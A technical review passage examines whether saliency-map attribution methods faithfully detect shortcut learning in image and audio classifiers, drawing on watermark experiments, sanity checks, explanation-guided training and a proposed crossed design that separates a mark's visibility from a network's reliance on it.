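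False alarms also matter more in a search than in a test. Suppose that 5% of networks rely on a shortcut, and that saliency maps lead a user to suspect 80% of those networks and 30% of sound ones. Out of 1,000 networks, the user would suspect 40 that have a shortcut and 285 that do not, so only about 12% of the suspicions would be correct. A benchmark that includes only networks with a planted artifact would measure the 80% detection rate but not the 30% false alarm rate.

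Newer systems collect evidence from many inputs to make the search easier. Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026) did this for sound in *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts*. They used five pairs of sounds, each made up of a target sound and another sound that occurred with it, such as applause with laughter. For each pair, they trained one classifier on recordings chosen because they contained both sounds, and another on recordings of the target without the other sound.

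The system explains a prediction by silencing short segments of a recording, measuring how the output changes, and keeping the 10% of the recording that matters most. Six audio-language models describe what remains. A language model then summarises the descriptions from 30 recordings as a few recurring concepts. The user gets the concepts on which at least three of the six models agree, as a list of words instead of 30 separate maps.

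Bolaños and colleagues considered a shortcut learned if the classifier did significantly better on recordings with the second sound than on recordings without it. Four of the five shortcuts met this criterion. But the two sets contain different recordings of the target, and one set may be easier. Comparing against the classifiers trained without the second sound corrects for this. The first two columns of the table give the advantage, in percentage points of recall, on recordings that contain the second sound. The third column is the first minus the second.

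| Target and second sound | Trained with it | Trained without it | Difference | Concept found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applause, laughter | 7.5 | −9.8 | 17.3 | "Laughter" |
| Dog, clock | −0.6 | −3.5 | 2.9 | None about clocks |
| Bird, wind | 17.6 | 8.3 | 9.3 | "Continuous sound" |
| Car, male speech | 13.0 | 0.6 | 12.4 | "Male speech" |
| Liquid, female speech | 26.8 | 0.0 | 26.8 | "Speaking" |

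The correction strengthens the case for laughter and roughly halves the effect of wind. Each test set had only about 50 recordings of the target, so these differences are rough. Still, the system clearly named the three shortcuts with the largest corrected effects and described wind only vaguely. It did not mention a clock for the dog recordings, where there was little sign of a shortcut.

Bolaños and colleagues stress that concepts such as laughter never appeared for the classifiers trained without the second sound. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because those classifiers' recordings had been chosen to exclude that sound. A better control would be to explain their predictions on recordings that contain laughter. If "laughter" appeared there too, the system might be reporting what is in the recording rather than what the classifier uses. The dog recordings suggest that the system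 doesn't report every sound in a recording, but they are only one case.

For the applause classifier trained without laughter, the system listed applause but also "beep", "crowd noise" and "explosion". Bolaños and colleagues trace the beeps to music that cut off abruptly and the explosions to applause mistaken for explosions. Crowd noise was present in 21 of the 30 recordings, and they present its discovery as a strength because the classifier might use it, but they did not test whether it does. A user who did not know which sound had been planted would have to investigate all three unexpected sounds.

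Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026), in *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, address the intermediate case in which the user suspects an attribute but does not know where in the image it influences the network. Their method needs two additional networks, one that predicts the suspected attribute and one that predicts the label after training on data in which the attribute is roughly balanced. The method divides each network's map into a grid and ranks the cells by their scores.

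Let $u$ be the ranks for the network under investigation, $v$ those for the attribute network and $w$ those for the balanced network. The method removes from $u$ and $v$ whatever a linear function of $w$ can predict, and correlates the remainders:

$$\rho = \mathrm{corr}\left(u - \hat{u}(w),\; v - \hat{v}(w)\right)$$

A high value means the investigated network and the attribute network emphasise similar places, beyond what the balanced network would explain. The method then finds which cells contribute most and groups pictures with similar patterns. This separates pictures with a shortcut in one corner from those with it in another, whereas an average over the whole data set could hide the shortcut.

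Achara and colleagues acknowledge that a cell can also contribute because both networks rank it lower than expected. A bright cell in the final map may therefore be one that neither network relied on much, so agreement about location does not by itself prove reliance. To check, they intervened in the networks. Masking or suppressing regions linked to the intended task made predictions substantially worse, while suppressing the shortcut regions and amplifying the task regions together generally reduced the performance gaps between groups of pictures. These results support using the maps to choose where to intervene. The user must still name the attribute and have labels for it before applying the method.

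## Whether a high score shows faithfulness

An edge detector can pass an artifact test without using any network. The Laplace filter, for example, adds the values of a pixel's four neighbours and subtracts four times the pixel's value. The result is zero where the picture is flat and large at sharp boundaries, so a white logo in the corner shows up clearly.

Attribution methods may do well for similar reasons. Many of them multiply gradients by pixel values, which favours bright pixels, and the filters in a network's early layers tend to respond to edges regardless of how later layers use them. Any high score on a conspicuous artifact might therefore reflect visual salience, meaning how much the artifact stands out in the image, rather than faithfulness. In XAI-TRIS, Clark and colleagues found that popular methods often did no better than random maps and edge detectors. *Feature salience*,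 a later paper by Clark and colleagues, tests the salience explanation on photographs.

### Watermarks that help and watermarks that do not

They took 9,600 photographs, half of cats and half of dogs, and made three versions of the collection that differ in which pictures have a watermark, a translucent light logo with a line of text. In the first version, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats have the watermark, so it helps to predict the label. In the second, half of each have it, so it doesn't help. The third has no watermarks. They trained 25 networks on each version, using five data splits with five random starts each, and tested every network on all three versions. The table gives the AUC for ranking dogs above cats.

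| Watermarks in training | Informative in test | Balanced in test | None in test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informative | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Balanced | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| None | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

The fall from 0.92 to 0.79 shows that the networks in the first row had learned the shortcut. They lost less when no picture had a watermark, because its absence then pushes every score towards "cat" and leaves the ranking largely intact. They had also learned the animals. On pictures with informative watermarks, a ranking by the watermark alone, with ties broken at random, has an AUC of

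$$0.8 \times 0.8 + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(0.8 \times 0.2 + 0.2 \times 0.8) = 0.80$$

and these networks did much better than that. Premise 2, that the network relies on the artifact, is therefore true of them only in part.

Clark and colleagues made two copies of each test picture, one with the watermark and one without, and computed maps for both with five attribution methods. Two of the methods are variants of LRP: LRP-ε, which adds a small constant to the denominator, and LRP-αβ, which weights positive and negative contributions separately. The next table gives the relative importance of the watermark's pixels in the marked copies, averaged over cats and dogs, where 1 is chance. In the unmarked copies, the relative importance of the same pixels ranged from 0.98 to 1.24 across the methods.

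| Method | Informative in training | Balanced in training | None in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeConvNet | 1.37 | 1.29 | 1.77 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.85 | 1.68 | 2.38 |
| GradientSHAP | 1.83 | 1.67 | 2.32 |
| LRP-ε | 1.91 | 1.71 | 2.25 |
| LRP-αβ | 2.03 | 1.70 | 3.03 |
| Laplace edge filter | 1.69 | 1.69 | 1.69 |
| Pixel values themselves | 1.40 | 1.40 | 1.40 |

The high scores in the first column don't by themselves show that the methods found the shortcut. Scores are almost as high in the second column, for networks that gained nothing from using the watermark, and higher still in the third, for networks trained without watermarks. On the balanced networks, integrated gradients and the edge filter score almost the same.

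These figures are for a watermark in a fixed place, but random places gave equivalent results. When the place is fixed, a faithful map of a network that had learned the shortcut should also highlight the area where the watermark would be in pictures without one. Integrated gradients barely did, giving that area a relative importance of 1.11, compared with 1.04 for the balanced networks.

### The size of the training effect

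Clark and colleagues also calculated how much of the variation in relative importance each factor explains. Across all three kinds of network, the presence of a watermark in the test picture explained between 45% (DeConvNet) and 67% (LRP-ε) of the variation. The difference between informative and balanced training explained 2% or 3%, depending on the method. They conclude that the maps mainly reflect the visual salience of the watermark and that what the network learned affects them only slightly.

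The percentages make the contrast look larger than it is, because variance explained grows with the square of a difference. For integrated gradients, adding the watermark raises its relative importance by 0.69, averaged over the informative and balanced networks. Training on informative watermarks instead of balanced ones raises it by 0.12, averaged over marked and unmarked pictures. The first effect is about 5.75 times the second. Squaring that gives about 33, close to the ratio of 35 between the 70% and 2% that Clark and colleagues report for these two kinds of network.

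The comparison is fairer when limited to marked pictures, because those are the ones a user would inspect for a watermark. On these pictures, informative training adds 0.17 to the score of integrated gradients, while the watermark's presence alone adds 0.65 in the balanced networks. Across the five methods, the watermark's presence has two to four times as much effect as training, and LRP-αβ responds most to training. All five methods score higher after informative training, so the maps do contain some information about the shortcut. Clark and colleagues accept that learning and novelty may both contribute.

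The shift is statistically significant for every method ($p < 10^{-16}$). The sample is the 1,440 test pictures, with each picture's score averaged over five networks from a single split of the data. The result therefore shows that the shift is consistent across pictures, but not how much it would vary with retraining.

### Bright pixels or sharp edges

The watermark is brighter than the photograph under it and full of sharp edges. To separate these two properties, Clark and colleagues reversed the colour code, so that 1 stood for the darkest value and 0 for the lightest, and trained new networks. The pictures would look the same to a person, the edge filter gives the same map, and the new networks were about as accurate as the old ones.

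With the reversed code, adding the watermark lowered its relative importance under GradientSHAP and LRP-ε in all three kinds of network. Under integrated gradients, its relative importance fell in the informative and balanced networks and did not visibly change in the third kind. DeConvNet and LRP-αβ, like the edge filter, still gave the watermark more importance when it was present.

The arithmetic of integrated gradients can explain the reversal. Take a linear score that gives weight $w$ to a pixel of brightness $b$, where $b$ runs from 0 to 1. With a baseline of zeros, the pixel's score has size $|w|\,b$. If the file stores $1-b$ instead, the same rule needs the weight $-w$ and an added constant, and the score has size

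$$|w|\,(1-b)$$

For a light pixel with $b = 0.9$, the score drops from $0.9\,|w|$ to $0.1\,|w|$, although neither the picture nor the decision has changed. The method measures the watermark's effect against a baseline of zeros, which is a black patch under one code and a white patch under the other.

The result is therefore more specific than the word "salience" suggests. The watermark is equally conspicuous to a viewer under both codes, so conspicuousness cannot explain why three methods reversed. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes a baseline of zeros as almost always wrong for images and recommends a blurred or average image instead. Clark and colleagues used the software's default settings, as many users would, so their finding applies to common practice. A better baseline might reduce the effect of brightness but would not obviously help DeConvNet or LRP-αβ.

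An experimenter who plants a watermark could use the clean original image as the baseline for integrated gradients. All the attribution would then fall on the watermark, because no other pixel differs, so the share of attribution on the watermark would be uninformative. But by completeness, the signed scores would add up to the change in output that the watermark causes, which is the quantity that matters for reliance.

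In a second experiment, Clark and colleagues changed the lightness of whole pictures. They took 30,000 photographs of animals and vehicles and stored each pixel as hue, lightness and saturation. In the informative version, they darkened half of the animal pictures and lightened half of the vehicle pictures. The networks relied heavily on lightness, with an AUC of 0.97 on such pictures and 0.64 when lightness no longer predicted the label. Yet every method except DeConvNet gave the lightness values more importance in lightened pictures and less in darkened ones, whether or not lightness had predicted the label in training. DeConvNet gave lightness extra importance in both darkened and lightened pictures, and only when lightness had predicted the label, as a faithful method might.

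The lightness result counters a possible objection to the watermark study, that the watermark was too weak a shortcut to show up in the maps. But it still has the baseline problem, because a method that multiplies by the pixel value will assign more importance to larger lightness values.

### Problems with the controls

The networks trained without watermarks are a poor control because the watermark still affects them. Their AUC falls from 0.90 on clean pictures to 0.87 with balanced watermarks and 0.85 with informative ones. Most informative watermarks are on dogs, so the further drop suggests that the unfamiliar mark tends to push the output towards "cat". Some of the high scores in the third column may therefore correctly reflect the watermark's effect on the output.

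The balanced networks are a better control, with an AUC of about 0.89 on all three test sets. But the watermark could still change a network's output for individual pictures without changing the AUC over a whole test set. The watermark may hide part of an animal, or the network may use the watermark's pixels as suppressors, to cancel its effect on the animal underneath. Clark and colleagues had matched pairs of marked and unmarked pictures, and comparing the network's outputs within each pair would have shown how much the watermark mattered.

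Taking absolute values may also have hidden some of what the methods can show. To a network that has learned the shortcut, the watermark is evidence for "dog", so its pixels' scores should mostly have the same sign, whereas in a balanced network the signs should be mixed. Suppose each of the watermark's 1,983 pixels has a score of size 1. The size of their sum is 1,983 if all the signs agree, but typically about 45 if the signs are random. Relative importance is the same in both cases because it uses absolute values.

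The study has other limits, most of which Clark and colleagues acknowledge. They used small networks of one basic design, with three convolutional layers, and did not adjust the attribution methods' settings. They did not test the plain gradient or Grad-CAM. They also did not control what the networks learned about the animals, and in some pictures the animal may receive as much importance as the watermark. Because relative importance divides by the average over the whole picture, a network that uses the animal less will give the watermark a higher relative importance even if the watermark's own scores stay the same.

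Clark and colleagues extend their conclusion to the horse watermark, which they say was discovered with LRP because it was conspicuous as well as informative. But conspicuousness alone cannot explain why LRP highlighted the watermark for the Fisher vector classifier and not for the deep network. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the two classifiers were so different that LRP had to work differently on each.

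Nobody seems to have published a direct reply to Clark and colleagues. The nearest thing to contrary evidence comes from a practical comparison. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) tested ways of correcting networks that rely on shortcuts, using little data and very strong false correlations. Methods that use explanations generally did better than those that don't. But the most consistent one alters pictures until the network changes its answer and adds them to the training data, so its success provides little evidence about saliency maps. The step that does depend on them groups pictures by their LRP maps to find the different strategies a network uses. It had trouble with complex features and with very small groups.

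### Replacing the network with a random one

If a map hardly changes when someone replaces the network, it can't be explaining that network. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) describes two checks based on this idea. One replaces the trained weights with random ones, either layer by layer from the output downwards or in a single layer at a time, and compares the maps before and after. The other trains a second network on randomly shuffled labels until it has memorised more than 95% of them, then compares its maps with those of one trained normally.

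The gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed clearly when the model's weights were randomised, while the Guided Backprop maps hardly changed however many layers were randomised. Integrated gradients and gradient times input fell in between. Their maps still showed a recognisable bird after several blocks of layers had been randomised. Their ranking of pixels by absolute score also stayed similar, but the ranking by signed score lost all resemblance to the original almost as soon as the top layers were randomised.

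This fits the watermark results well. Relative importance uses absolute scores, so it keeps the part of these maps that resembles the picture and discards the signs, which depend on the weights. Adebayo and colleagues also note that LRP-ε equals gradient times input in some networks, which may be why LRP-ε reversed along with GradientSHAP when the colour code changed. Clark and colleagues left out the two methods that passed the checks most clearly.

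Passing the sanity check only shows that a map depends on the weights. A program that used the weights to seed random noise would also pass. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, add that failing may not prove much either. If a picture contains only a handwritten digit on a black background, even an untrained network may respond mainly to the digit, so the trained and untrained networks' maps could both be right to highlight it. The similarity would then come from the task, not from a fault in the method.

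They propose averaging over different tasks $t$ for which the same picture $x$ could have served. If $S(x; M)$ is the map for network $M$, $M_t$ is a network trained on task $t$ and $M'$ is a random network, the effect of training on the map is

$$\Lambda(x) = \sum_t \big(S(x; M_t) - S(x; M')\big)\,\Pr(t \mid x)$$

Yona and Greenfeld derive this from a causal graph and call the task a confounder, because it determines both the picture and the trained network. "Confounder" may be the wrong name, since comparing two maps of the same picture already removes the picture's influence. They are still right in practice that "trained" can mean many things, and that a method that seems insensitive to training on one task may be sensitive to training on another.

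In one experiment, they added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to pictures of digits. One network learned to name the addition and another to name the digit, each with 99% accuracy. Guided Backprop highlighted the added shape for the first network and the digit for the second, although Adebayo and colleagues had found it insensitive to the network. In another experiment, each picture combined two small photographs, only one of which determined the label. Guided Backprop and the gradient highlighted the relevant photograph for the trained network, but both photographs for a random network.

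These examples refute the claim that Guided Backprop never depends on what the network learned. They don't show how often it is faithful, because Yona and Greenfeld judge the maps by eye from a few pictures. The network for the paired photographs was also only about 77% accurate, so it may sometimes have used the wrong photograph. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the checks, done carefully, may be too weak to tell methods apart, since both methods now pass. Their method is more useful for an artifact test than this conclusion. They compared two trained networks on a single picture for which the correct maps are known to differ.

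### Changing the map without changing the network's reasons

Training can also change a saliency map without making it show what the network uses. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) studied explanation-guided learning, which tries to make a network rely on the right part of a picture by supplying the location of that part during training. They pasted items of clothing onto photographs and planted one of three shortcuts: a coloured square in the corner, a matching type of background, or a tint over the whole picture. The shortcut matched the label in 50%, 80% or 95% of the training pictures.

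To measure reliance without any maps, they showed the networks the clothing alone on a plain background and the shortcut alone, and subtracted one accuracy from the other:

$$\Phi = A_{\text{object}} - A_{\text{shortcut}}$$

A positive value means the network does better with the object alone. Unguided networks relied more on the shortcut as it became a better predictor, so the planting had worked.

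Dembinsky and colleagues then compared two kinds of guidance. One changes the pictures, chiefly by adding copies that show only the clothing. The other changes the map by penalising gradients outside the clothing or rewarding a gradient map that matches the clothing's outline.

| Kind of guidance | Largest average gain in accuracy | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| Training on the clothing alone | 4.8 points | More reliance on the clothing, mainly when the shortcut is a square or a strongly predictive background |
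| Training on the map | 1.6 points | Up to 14 points more attribution on the clothing |

The accuracies are for a ResNet-18 on pictures with random shortcuts. They are probably somewhat too high, because Dembinsky and colleagues chose the guidance strength by its accuracy on those same test pictures.

In the second row, the maps moved towards the clothing a good deal more than the networks' behaviour did. Gradient maps improved most, since they resemble the map used in training, while occlusion, LIME and SHAP improved less. This could happen through saturation, if a network learns not to react to tiny changes in the square but still gives a different answer when the square is missing.

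Improving the network's behaviour did not reliably improve its maps' results on a deletion test either. When the square matched the label in 95% of training pictures, combining all the types of guidance made the network more accurate and more reliant on the clothing, and its maps highlighted the clothing more. Yet the maps did worse on the deletion test, in which Dembinsky and colleagues compared the effects of deleting high-scoring pixels first and deleting low-scoring pixels first. They suggest that guidance had changed the maps more than it had changed the network, which still reacted to the square.

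The deletion test may be partly responsible. It filled deleted areas with the average colour, and the guidance had included pictures of clothing on a background of that colour, so the guided network had learned to handle deletion, unlike the unguided one. A version of the test that added noise instead of deleting areas gave similar results overall, so this is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

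These networks show that a map can change far more than the network's reliance on an artifact does. Because they were trained specifically to change their maps, they don't show how often this happens in ordinary training. The risk is most direct for a developer who tries to remove a watermark's influence by penalising gradients in the watermarked region and then checks the result with gradient maps.

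### Crossing reliance with visibility

The easiest precaution is to compare a saliency map with one made without any network. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues, 2026) used three such maps while testing a detector of AI-generated photographs in product reviews: random noise, a blob in the centre, and the edges of the picture. A map had to beat them on a deletion test by a margin clearly above zero. On photographs with a small AI edit, the blob matched the edited region as well as the best attribution map did. But deleting what the blob highlighted affected the detector no more than deleting random areas did, whereas deleting what the map highlighted had a larger effect for twelve of the seventeen maps compared with random ones.

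An earlier version of the detector classified 96 of 100 edited photographs as real, and for that version no map measurably outperformed a random one. If a network doesn't respond to a mark, researchers cannot use the mark to rank attribution methods. Kuturin and colleagues stress that beating a blind map is necessary but doesn't prove that a map is faithful. The attribution method may follow brightness or texture more closely than the blind map does and still miss what the network learned.

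A control model gives a stronger comparison because the picture stays the same and only what the network has learned differs. If a method scores a logo at 1.85 for a network that relies on it and at 1.68 for one that doesn't, at most 0.17 of the score can be due to the reliance. The control model's training images must include the logo, and its output must not change when the logo appears.

The best design would vary how much a network relies on a mark separately from how visible the mark is. The experimenter trains two networks on animal pictures, using a bright mark in one corner and a faint mark in another, and scrambles the original labels so that the animals don't predict them. In the first network's training set, the bright mark appears on every picture labelled "cat" and no others, while the faint mark appears on a random half of each class. In the second network's training set, the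 marks swap roles. Each mark appears equally often in both sets, and both networks should classify a test picture with both marks as "cat".

Let $s_1$ and $s_2$ be the relative importance that a method gives a mark in the maps of the first and second network. The effects of learning are

$$D_{\text{bright}} = s_1(\text{bright}) - s_2(\text{bright}), \qquad D_{\text{faint}} = s_2(\text{faint}) - s_1(\text{faint})$$

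A map that depends only on the picture gives zero for both, whether it follows brightness, edges or a favourite corner. A method that tracks reliance should give two positive values. Suppose that a method gives the bright mark 3 and the faint one 1 for their looks alone, and adds 0.5 to whichever mark the network uses:

| Mark | Network that uses the bright mark | Network that uses the faint mark |
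|---|---|---|
| Bright | 3.5 | 3.0 |
| Faint | 1.0 | 1.5 |

Both differences are 0.5, so the method picks up what the networks learned. But a user with only the second network's map would wrongly conclude that the network relies on the bright mark. An ordinary artifact test with a bright logo would include only the first column, where the method looks excellent. The experimenter should therefore report the differences, which show whether the method responds to learning. The experimenter should also report how often the mark that the network uses gets the higher score within a single map, because users need to know whether to trust one map.

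Earlier studies have used parts of this design. Yang and Kim compared an object network with a scene network on the same pictures, Zhou and colleagues scrambled the labels, and Yona and Greenfeld had two networks name different objects. Clark and colleagues came closest to crossing the two factors, but their watermark was always conspicuous and their networks could also use the animals.

Removing each mark in turn would confirm that the networks use the intended one. The experimenter also needs several networks of each kind, because the differences may be small. If a method's average score varied between networks with a standard deviation of 0.2, ten networks of each kind would give a standard error of about 0.09 on each difference. An effect of 0.17, like that of integrated gradients in the watermark study, would be barely distinguishable from chance, even with thousands of test pictures.

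Passing the test shows that a method is faithful for one learned shortcut, because its maps distinguish a network that uses a particular mark from one that does not. The test doesn't measure whether the method can show how a network recognises a cat. Because the labels were scrambled, learning what a cat looks like would not have helped either network predict them. The evidence for a cat may also be spread across its ears, fur and outline rather than concentrated in a single mark in a corner.
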